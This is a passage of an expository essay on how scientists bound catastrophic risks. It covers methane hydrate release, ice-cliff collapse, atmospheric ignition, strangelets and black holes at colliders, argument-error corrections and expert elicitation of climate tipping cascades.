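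The shells and the rise in atmospheric methane are both compatible with the hypothesis, but neither is a good test of it. The shells suggest that methane escaped from the sea floor at that site, but they do not show how much reached the air. Wetlands could also explain the atmospheric rise, since they expand and emit more methane when the climate turns warmer and wetter.

### Fifty billion tonnes

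Public concern later moved to the East Siberian Arctic Shelf, a wide, very shallow sea over permafrost that flooded after the ice age. In 2010 Natalia Shakhova and colleagues reported, from thousands of measurements, that more than 80 percent of the shelf's bottom water and more than half of its surface water held more methane than it would in balance with the air. The team estimated that the shelf released about 8 million tonnes of carbon a year as methane, about as much as earlier estimates for the entire world ocean.

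That measurement was important, but it had no earlier baseline, so it could not show that the release was growing, and it did not identify hydrate as the source. Brett Thornton and colleagues measured methane in the air and surface water from a ship in 2014 and estimated a smaller flux, about 3 million tonnes a year.

In 2013 Gail Whiteman, Chris Hope and Peter Wadhams published a comment in *Nature* on the economic cost of a much larger release. They assumed that 50 billion tonnes of methane would escape from this shelf, between 2015 and 2025 in their main case, and calculated an average cost of 60 trillion dollars. Shakhova's group had earlier called an abrupt release of up to that size highly possible. The 50 billion tonnes was an input to the economic model, just as 5 million tonnes of soot was an input to the climate models of nuclear winter, so the model's output was not evidence that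 the release would occur.

The assumed release of 50 billion tonnes was extreme. The atmosphere now contains about 1,930 parts per billion (ppb) of methane, or about 5.3 billion tonnes at 2.75 million tonnes per ppb. The assumed release is more than nine times that amount. Spread over ten years, it would be 5 billion tonnes a year, about eight times present emissions from all natural and human sources together and several hundred times what Shakhova's team had estimated for the shelf.

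Methane stays in the air for about ten years on average before chemical reactions remove it. About 32 billion tonnes of the release would still be there at the end of the decade, six times what the air holds now. The real figure would be higher, because large amounts of methane use up the molecules that destroy it.

Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at NASA, objected that the Arctic was warmer than today early in the present interglacial and in the one before, yet ice cores show no such methane burst in either. Ice cores blur short spikes because air moves through old snow for decades or centuries before the ice seals it in, but a burst this large would still be visible. Releasing 50 billion tonnes at once would add about 18,000 ppb of methane to the atmosphere. With a ten-year lifetime, the addition would average about 900 ppb over two centuries, whereas total natural methane levels in the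 800,000-year ice-core record never exceeded about 800 ppb.

### Isotopes in trapped air

Natural rises in methane could mask a smaller release, so researchers had to identify the source of the gas to detect one. Carbon-13 was of limited use because microbes produce much of the methane in both hydrates and wetlands. Deuterium, the heavy isotope of hydrogen, was more promising. Methane from marine hydrates contains more of it than wetland methane does, because wetland microbes use rainwater, which is poor in deuterium.

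In 2006, Todd Sowers measured deuterium in methane from a Greenland ice core across three abrupt warmings. If hydrates had caused the rises in atmospheric methane during those warmings, the deuterium ratio should have gone up, but it stayed level or fell. A defender of the hydrate explanation could still reply that new northern wetlands, whose methane is especially poor in deuterium, had masked the signal from hydrates.

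Radiocarbon rules out that reply. Living plants take up radioactive carbon-14 from the air, and it passes into the methane that wetlands produce. Carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years, so the methane in old hydrate contains almost none. At the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold spell that ended about 11,600 years ago, methane in the air rose by about half. If hydrates had supplied the whole rise, about a third of all the methane in the air would have lacked carbon-14.

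Vasilii Petrenko and colleagues tested this in 2017 with ice from Taylor Glacier in Antarctica, where ancient ice lies at the surface. Each measurement needed about a tonne of ice and a correction for the carbon-14 that cosmic rays create inside it. The team found with 95 percent confidence that old carbon of every kind, including hydrates, permafrost and gas trapped under ice sheets, supplied at most 19 percent of the rise.

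In 2020, Michael Dyonisius and colleagues extended the record to cover much of the warming at the end of the ice age. Old sources emitted less than 19 million tonnes of methane a year, again with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 50 billion tonnes would take more than 2,600 years to escape.

Carolyn Ruppel and John Kessler explained in a 2017 review why so little methane from hydrates reaches the air. Most hydrate lies so deep in the sediment that warming takes centuries or longer to reach it. Microbes in the mud consume much of the methane that does escape, and bubbles from deep water usually dissolve before they reach the surface, leaving the gas in the water, where other microbes can consume it. Ruppel and Kessler thought that hydrate was probably breaking down at some sites already, but found no conclusive proof that its methane was reaching the air. The IPCC judged in its Sixth Assessment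 that hydrates were very unlikely to noticeably change the course of emissions this century.

### Why the ice cores settled more

Radiocarbon measurements cannot distinguish hydrates from other old sources of methane, so finding a large amount of radiocarbon-free methane would have left the cause uncertain. Finding almost none was much more informative because it limited how much all the old sources combined could have emitted. The result contradicted a testable prediction of the hypothesis, and its defenders could not easily revise the hypothesis to fit.

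Specialists have largely refuted the idea that the clathrate gun caused the abrupt warmings covered by the isotope records. That idea was the main historical support for expecting a sudden release today. The end of the ice age is only a partial guide to the future, which may become warmer than any period in the ice cores. A slow leak over thousands of years therefore remains possible, but this is no positive reason to expect a release of 50 billion tonnes in a decade. No ice survives from the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, a rapid warming 56 million years ago. Carbon-13 dropped sharply at that time, which fits a release of hydrate, but other sources of carbon could also explain the drop with little or no hydrate, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

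Past sea levels don't provide a comparable test of cliff collapse, because ice lost from a collapsing cliff raises the sea as much as the same amount of ice carried there by a fast-flowing glacier. A better estimate of Pliocene sea level could rule out models that melt too little ice, but modellers could still reproduce the higher sea level through several different mechanisms.

The shape of old icebergs might help show whether ice cliffs collapsed in the past. In 2017, Matthew Wise and colleagues reported on grooves that drifting icebergs had cut into the floor of Pine Island Bay, in West Antarctica, about 12,000 years ago. They inferred from the grooves that the icebergs had broken from tall cliffs rather than from the edge of a floating ice shelf. The grooves are more distinctive evidence than any shoreline, but they bear on the third link in the proposed chain, the collapse of a cliff,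 and are only indirect evidence that each collapse caused the next.

Rapid retreat alone would not settle the question either. In 2025 Naomi Ochwat and colleagues reported that Hektoria Glacier, on the Antarctic Peninsula, had retreated about 8 km in two months of 2022. They attributed this to thin ice on a flat bed, which began to float and broke up, rather than to runaway cliff collapse. To confirm the fourth link, glaciologists would need to watch a tall ice front fail repeatedly and measure the height of each new cliff, the thickness of the ice behind it and the speed of its flow. If the cliffs kept failing even as the glacier thinned and sped up, this would show that the negative feedbacks in Morlighem's simulations were too weak to stop the collapse.

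## Looking for a bound: atmospheric ignition and particle colliders

The radiocarbon in old Antarctic ice limited how much methane could have come from hydrates, so researchers did not have to model how it escaped. Physicists have looked for similar bounds on catastrophes that nobody could model in full. Some bounds come from calculations showing that a process cannot keep itself going, and others from observations that the same process has happened many times elsewhere without causing a catastrophe. Either kind of bound can fail if the argument behind it is flawed.

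### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the air?

During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether its heat could start a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for it to fuse too, the reaction would spread round the world.

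Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the case against atmospheric ignition in a Los Alamos report of 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion. They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation, which electrons give off when nuclei deflect them. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the air cools and the reaction dies out, however hot the air was at the start.

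The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, even though the three physicists assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than anyone had reason to expect. But the safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, shrank as the temperature rose. It fell to about 1.6 just above 10 million electronvolts (more than 100 billion degrees), where fusion would replace roughly 60 percent of the energy lost. Only a bomb much larger than any then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. In so large a volume, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would widen the margin again.

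The report's argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and the three physicists allowed a "distant probability" that air could burn in a more complicated way than they had analysed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) nevertheless considers the refutation fairly definitive.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. She reported that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. No such figure can be derived from the 1946 report. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Hans Bethe about the figure in 2000. Bethe, who had worked on the problem, replied that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. The energy balance rules out ignition if the physics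 is right, but it doesn't give the probability that the physics is wrong.

### Strangelets

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces the alarm about it to a reply that the physicist Frank Wilczek meant to be reassuring. In 1999 he answered a published letter about black holes by explaining that RHIC could not credibly make one. He also mentioned another disaster, involving strangelets, which he considered "not plausible".

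A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. If such matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus and absorb it. It would then capture electrons until its charge was negative again, attract another nucleus, and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and do no harm.

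Brookhaven's director commissioned a review from four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* lists four conditions for a disaster: strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough to do damage, their stable form must carry a negative charge, and the collisions must be able to make such lumps. The team had theoretical reasons to doubt all four conditions and thought the last especially unlikely.

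They also estimated how often RHIC would produce a dangerous strangelet. In earlier experiments, each extra proton or neutron made a clump about 50 times rarer, and they assumed that each strange quark would make it another five times rarer. A clump of two particles forms about once per collision, so a dangerous strangelet as heavy as 20 particles, with 22 strange quarks, would form about once in 10⁴⁶ collisions (50¹⁸ × 5²²). RHIC was due to produce only 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. The estimate is reassuring, but it assumes that strangelets, which nobody has observed, would follow a pattern seen in ordinary nuclei.

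The second argument for safety was empirical. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei, and they have been striking the Moon's bare rock for about five billion years. In that time, iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei in the lunar soil about 10²⁸ times with at least the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, and none of these collisions turned the Moon into strange matter.

However, when a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest on the Moon, the debris flies on at high speed, and a strangelet in it would probably break up against other nuclei. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. To allow for this difference, the team counted only one in a million lunar collisions. Dividing the number of RHIC collisions by that reduced count gives an upper limit on the risk.

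| Collisions assumed to be as dangerous as RHIC's | Number on the Moon, after the reduction | Upper limit on the risk from RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| iron on iron, lower energy | 10²² | 1 in 50 billion |
| gold on iron, lower energy | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 500,000 |
| iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | none |

The limit weakens as the natural collisions become more like those in the collider, and the closest match gives no limit. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because theory suggests that lower energies favour strangelets and that iron is a reasonable substitute for gold.

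In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) assumed, more pessimistically, that strangelets form only at rest relative to the collision. No strangelet made on the Moon would then survive, so they considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space instead. These collisions are rare, but slow strangelets from them would remain in the gas between the stars and end up inside new stars, destroying them in explosions resembling supernovae.

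If each collision has a probability p of making a slow strangelet, the average new star would contain 10¹⁶p of them. A galaxy with 25 billion stars, each lasting about 10 billion years, would then lose 2.5 × 10¹⁶p stars a year. Astronomers observe at most about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and the team assumed that strangelets could cause no more than half of these. So p must be below 10⁻¹⁹, which means the risk from ten years of RHIC is at most 1 in 50 million.

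This bound fails if a strangelet lasts long enough to come to rest in the collider's shielding, about a ten-millionth of a second, but decays long before it could reach a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, adds that a growing strangelet in space might turn into something harmless or break up at a lower speed than the team assumed. A short lifetime does not affect the lunar bound, so each bound covers some cases that the other misses. But both fail if, for example, strangelets form only at rest and decay within a year. Jaffe and colleagues found such combinations contrived, but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

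### What the Moon's survival shows

The first version of the Brookhaven review, from 1999, gave about 1 in 10,000 as one of its limits on the chance of destroying the Earth, and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. In a note added to his paper in 2015, Kent suggested how they had come to make it.

If a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, then by the review's most cautious calculation, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. When the expected number of independent rare events is n, the chance that none happens is e⁻ⁿ. The Moon's chance of survival would therefore have been e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero, so its survival seems to imply an enormous margin of safety.

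But the Moon's survival only rules out a near-certain catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe at RHIC is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon falls in proportion, from 10,000 to 1. The Moon's chance of survival is then e⁻¹, or 37 percent, so its survival would not be surprising.

| Probability of catastrophe at RHIC | Dangerous strangelets expected on the Moon | Moon's chance of survival |
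|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the Moon's survival rules out only risks above about 3 in 10,000. Dar and colleagues made a related mistake when they concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their limit allowed, RHIC would produce one dangerous strangelet on average in that time, which means a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth.

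Kent also objected to calling such limits reassuring. With six billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 50 million amounts to 120 expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 amounts to 60,000. By the same calculation, Compton's three in a million would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths in the world of 1945. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. British rules for nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk to a small group of people below one in a million. He argued that applying the same standard to the whole population would require a yearly risk of catastrophe far below 10⁻¹⁵.

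Kent multiplied the limit by the world's population only to ask whether the limit was enough reassurance by itself, and for that purpose the calculation is sound. De Rújula called such a multiplication "absurd", which it would be if the result were a forecast, because a limit is compatible with a true risk of zero. In their revised review, Jaffe and colleagues leave open what limit would be acceptable and rely mainly on theory. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the strength of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

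### Black holes

Physicists also said in 1999 that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at CERN near Geneva, might do so if space has extra dimensions that make gravity stronger at very short distances. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the safety case then changed. CERN's 2003 report relied on Hawking radiation, which should make tiny black holes evaporate almost at once, but nobody had confirmed it by experiment. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned more work.

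*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) does not depend on any single theory. Giddings and Mangano first argue from general quantum principles that these black holes would evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. They then suppose that this is wrong and the black holes are stable. Most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that form them are charged. Cosmic rays would have made the same charged black holes in the atmosphere, and the Earth has survived even though it would have stopped them. This argument would not apply to a black hole that lost its charge, but losing charge relies on much the same quantum principles as evaporation.

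Finally, they suppose that the black holes are both stable and neutral. Those made by cosmic rays would be fast enough to pass through the Earth, whereas a collider might make some slow enough for the Earth to capture. The danger depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger form to the familiar one. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a captured black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to become dangerous. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, but these dense stars are known to last a billion years or more. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies at every distance. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in stars, so their errors are more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it.

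Such a bound applies only to the energies it was calculated for, so Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016) for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

### Observers exist only where the catastrophe did not happen

Giddings and Mangano's argument about charged black holes rests partly on the Earth's survival, as did an older argument about vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough collision might push a small region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ cosmic-ray collisions at energies like RHIC's had already occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. From this, Jaffe and colleagues put the risk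 of vacuum decay from RHIC's gold collisions below 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a gap in this reasoning. If a safe universe has 1,000 inhabited planets and a dangerous one has lost 990 of its 1,000 to catastrophes, observers on the remaining ten see the same unbroken history as observers in the safe universe. The likelihood ratio for "our planet has survived" is therefore 1, so survival doesn't favor either universe. Some philosophers reply that observers are more likely to find themselves in the universe that contains more of them, which would make survival some evidence of safety, but that principle is disputed.

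One remedy is to use objects whose destruction would have left us alive. Tegmark and Bostrom point to the other planets of the solar system, planets that astronomers have seen crossing in front of other stars, and stars more than 10 billion years old. The Moon is less suitable because its destruction could have killed us too. Dar and colleagues estimated that conversion to strange matter releases several million electronvolts per proton or neutron. If the Moon converted quickly, the Earth could receive more energy than it gets from 100 million years of sunlight. Searches for strangelets also avoid the problem, because harmless, positively charged strangelets would leave observers alive to find them. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports that a search led by Jack Sandweiss, one of the Brookhaven reviewers, found no candidates.

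Nobody can see distant regions that vacuum decay has destroyed, because the destruction arrives together with the light. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore estimated the risk from when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late among habitable planets. If vacuum decay were common, few regions would survive that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once per billion years. They assumed that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to cause a disaster, which gave an upper bound of 10⁻¹² a year on the risk from accelerators.

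Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the inference from the Earth's age was a fundamental error. If a catastrophe can strike only planets that already exist, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so the date of formation is no evidence about the risk. This objection is right for strangelets and asteroids, but it is weaker for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region whether or not its planets had formed. Vacuum decay was also the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed their argument. Kent also disputed the factor of 1,000, because it shrinks to 10 under the Brookhaven review's more cautious assumptions. The limit would then be 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

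*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies the same reasoning to the Earth's geological record. Observers can study such a record only on a planet where no catastrophe prevented them from evolving, so the record is most misleading about the worst events. This bias affects the ice-core tests of methane release much less, because a burst at the end of the ice age would probably have left people alive to study it.

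### When the argument itself is wrong

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published their correction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, cite this as an example of argument error. A safety report, they point out, gives the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

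P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a careful report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader might think there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the reader's total, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

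With the same two assumptions, the correction shrinks quickly as the reported risk rises.

| Reported risk | Risk after allowing for argument error |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 9.99% |

Even if a flaw in the argument made catastrophe certain, a reported risk of 10 percent would rise only to 10.09 percent. The correction therefore matters a good deal for colliders but very little for the Atlantic circulation, where the IPCC's "very unlikely" meant a risk of up to 10 percent.

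A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Physics may have a lower rate, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

To estimate the chance of a flaw more carefully, they divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. The argument is sound only if the theory is adequate, the model built from it is adequate, and the calculation is correct. Each has failed in well-known cases:

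- **Theory.** In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have allowed for radioactivity, which was then unknown.
- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
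- **Calculation.** NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied figures in imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The categories can overlap. Kelvin's model was flawed as well as his theory, because he assumed that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction. The engineer John Perry pointed out in 1895 that a partly fluid interior would allow a much greater age. Long arguments are especially prone to error. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the paper by Dar and colleagues. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error, far more than the risk the paper was meant to bound.

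Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, an error could also mean that the true risk is lower, but a reported risk of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. They do not think their method forbids every action, such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can suggest how dropping a pencil would end the world, so not dropping it seems equally likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel. The method also applies to their own paper. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the reported one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 percent chance that they are right still raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

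The weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality is flawed. P(X|not A) would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. Jaffe and colleagues had already partly answered this by noting that a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument does not make strangelets any easier to produce. A mistake in the supernova rate, for example, would make Dar and colleagues' argument unsound, but it would not give strange matter a negative charge. Most flaws of this kind leave the danger as unlikely as before. A mistake in the underlying theory is more serious, because it could undermine several safeguards at once.

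Ord and colleagues say that a second, independent argument can reduce the remaining risk. They credit Giddings and Mangano with providing one, because the evidence from white dwarfs holds even if the theory of evaporation is wrong. They also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team look for dangers while another makes the case for safety, as Kent had suggested in 2000. Such independence was hard to find for the LHC. According to Johnson, all five members of its safety group were physicists in CERN's theory division, and Giddings was expecting a visiting position there when he wrote the paper the group relied on.

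## Gathering expert judgement: climate tipping cascades

Physicists could bound the risk from colliders because similar collisions had already happened many times in nature. Nobody has found a comparable bound for a climate cascade, in which the tipping of one system makes another more likely to tip. The warm period before the last ice age was at most about 1.5 °C warmer than the pre-industrial climate, so the lack of a runaway then is weak evidence about what would happen at 2 °C or more. The most detailed climate models can't simulate a whole cascade. Researchers therefore ask specialists for their judgement, and the result depends a good deal on how they ask and how they combine the answers.

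### The Hothouse Earth chain

In *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene*, Steffen, Rockström and colleagues (2018) suggested that the planet as a whole might have a tipping point at about 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. Beyond it, the world would keep warming even as people cut their emissions, until it reached "Hothouse Earth", a state hotter than any warm period of the past 1.2 million years. According to the press release, that state would be 4 to 5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, with the sea 10 to 60 m higher.

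Climate scientists use the term "tipping element" for a large part of the climate system that may have a tipping point. The Hothouse Earth argument has six links:

1. The world warms by about 2 °C.
2. This tips the most sensitive elements, such as the Greenland ice sheet.
3. Their tipping warms the world further, as do forests and oceans that absorb less carbon dioxide than before.
4. The extra warming, or a direct effect such as meltwater entering the ocean, tips less sensitive elements.
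5. The sequence continues without further help from human emissions until the climate settles in a much hotter state.
6. Harvests, coasts and societies suffer severe damage.

Earlier studies had estimated thresholds for the second link, and the team added numbers for the third. They listed five carbon feedbacks and the extra warming each would cause by 2100 in a world about 2 °C warmer.

| Feedback | Extra warming by 2100 (°C) | Range (°C) |
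|---|---|---|
| Land and ocean absorb a smaller share of emissions | 0.25 | 0.13–0.37 |
| Permafrost thaws | 0.09 | 0.04–0.16 |
| Boreal forest dies back | 0.06 | 0.02–0.10 |
| Amazon forest dies back | 0.05 | 0.03–0.11 |
| Ocean bacteria respire more | 0.02 | none given |
| Total | 0.47 | 0.24–0.66 |

(The upper ends of the rows add up to 0.76, not 0.66.)

An extra 0.47 °C on top of 2 °C is 0.235 °C per degree of warming. If every further degree caused the same response, the feedback factor f would be 0.235, far below the value of 1 needed for a runaway, and the 2 °C would grow to 2/(1 − 0.235), or 2.6 °C.

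Steffen and colleagues argued that some processes, including permafrost thaw and the loss of polar ice, could start this century and grow over centuries or millennia. They did not claim that the five carbon feedbacks would be enough by 2100. In 2020, Nico Wunderling and colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated that losing the Arctic's summer sea ice, the mountain glaciers and the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica would add about 0.43 °C. Together with the carbon feedbacks, this brings warming to roughly 2.9 °C, though most of the ice's share would arrive very slowly. The quantified feedbacks therefore don't reach 4 °C, and the case for Hothouse Earth depends on feedbacks that have not been quantified.

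The fourth link has some support from the ice ages, when changes in the Atlantic circulation repeatedly warmed the south while the north was cold. This shows that distant parts of the climate affect each other, though in a much colder world. For the future, the team mapped the tipping elements and used expert elicitation to draw the arrows between them.

No calculation supports the fifth link. The team arrived at 2 °C by "taking a risk-averse approach", and they called their work an initial analysis that needed quantitative modelling. Their 2 °C is therefore a precaution rather than an estimate of where the threshold lies.

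### Fifty-two experts and five systems

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) carried out the one broad elicitation of how tipping elements interact, published as *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts filled in an interactive computer questionnaire. Nine declined to give any probabilities, which left 43.

The published results cover five events: a near-shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift towards lasting El Niño conditions in the Pacific. The team defined each event by its end state so that all the experts would judge the same thing. For the Amazon, at least half the forest had to turn into savannah, grassland or a more seasonal forest, with people clearing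 no more than 20 percent of it.

Each expert chose the events they knew about, and 10 to 16 experts gave probabilities for each event. Because an ice sheet can take thousands of years to melt, they judged whether warming by 2200 would trigger an event, meaning start it or make it unavoidable.

The team asked for a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. For a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, the lower probability can be read as the most the expert would pay, and the upper as the least they would sell it for. Someone who knows nothing about the event would give 0 and 1. Before naming these bounds, the experts said whether triggering or not triggering was more likely, and crossed out verbal descriptions that didn't fit their belief. The program checked their answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

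A third of the experts' probability intervals covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1. The experts also disagreed with each other, but their concern clearly grew with warming. The lower bound was zero in 71 percent of intervals under low warming, 33 percent under medium warming and 10 percent under high warming.

The experts then said how their probability for one event would change if they learned that another had been triggered. For 12 of the 20 ordered pairs of events, most respondents expected some effect, and for 7 of these 12 they expected the first event to make the second more likely. Only one or two experts gave a physical reason for the link from the Atlantic circulation to the Amazon, and the team called this link particularly speculative.

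### Combining the answers

Kriegler and colleagues averaged the lower and upper probabilities separately, using only estimates from the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about each event. Because they saw no good reason to trust every expert equally, they also varied the weight given to each expert and looked for the most cautious result.

Suppose three experts give lower probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.6. With equal weights, the average is 0.27. If each weight can move by 50 percent either way, the average is lowest, at 0.17, when the expert who said 0 gets half the weight, the one who said 0.2 gets a third and the one who said 0.6 gets a sixth. If each weight can move by 100 percent, the average can fall to 0.07, with two thirds of the weight on the first expert, a third on the second and none on the third.

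The team combined the pooled figures with the answers about interactions to get lower bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the five events.

| Warming above the year 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, weights free to vary by 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Low (below 2 °C) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Medium (2–4 °C) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| High (above 4 °C) | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The most often quoted figures, 0.16 and 0.56, are cautious lower bounds. The upper bounds are almost uninformative because all but one were about 1.

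The warming ranges are measured from the year 2000, which was already about 0.6 °C warmer than pre-industrial times. "Medium" warming therefore means roughly 2.6 to 4.6 °C above pre-industrial levels, the baseline governments use. The 2 °C in the Hothouse Earth paper falls in the low range, where the cautious lower bound was zero.

These are also probabilities of at least one event, not of a cascade. If two events each have a probability of 0.3 and are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. If they always occur together, it is only 0.3. So if the individual probabilities stay the same, a stronger tendency to cascade lowers the chance of at least one event while raising the chance of several.

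The team pointed out two possible biases. Participation was voluntary, so worried experts may have been more willing to answer, and asking about an event can make it seem more likely. They argued that experts could counter the second bias by setting the lower bound of their probability range at zero, and many did. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't address the first bias.

### Weighting experts by their record

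Kriegler and colleagues could not score their experts on past performance. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues scored theirs in 2019, when they asked 22 ice-sheet specialists how much Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level. They used a method developed by a member of their team, the mathematician Roger Cooke.

The experts first answer test questions from their own field, for which the organisers know or will learn the true answers. For each question they give three figures, which they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. If an expert's uncertainty is realistic, about 5 percent of the true answers will fall below the lowest figure, 45 percent in each of the two bands between the figures, and 5 percent above the highest. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly realistic expert would, by chance, miss these shares by at least as much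 as this expert did. Here are the scores for three invented experts after 20 questions.

| Expert | True answers below the lowest figure | In the two middle bands | Above the highest figure | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 1 | 8 and 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Somewhat overconfident | 3 | 7 and 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Very overconfident | 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

The method multiplies this score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. It gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. If all three experts above gave equally narrow ranges, the realistic one would receive about 90 percent of the weight instead of a third.

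For 2 °C of warming, Bamber's experts gave a median of 26 cm of sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2100, with a 5 percent chance of more than 81 cm. For 5 °C, the figures were 51 and 178 cm. With other sources of sea-level rise included, the chance of more than 2 m at 5 °C was above 5 percent. The team also asked how an extreme loss from one ice sheet would change the odds of an extreme loss from another, since the chance of a very large total depends heavily on whether extreme losses occur together. The experts were more uncertain than those in a similar exercise a few years earlier, despite better models and longer records.

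Researchers have tested Cooke's method by setting the weights with some of the test questions and checking them on the rest. The method has mostly done better than equal weights, which is good evidence that calibration carries over from one set of answerable questions to another. It is harder to know whether it carries over to ice sheets in 2100, because an expert might judge next year's melt well and still share a mistake about cliff collapse with the whole field.

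### Simulating the dominoes

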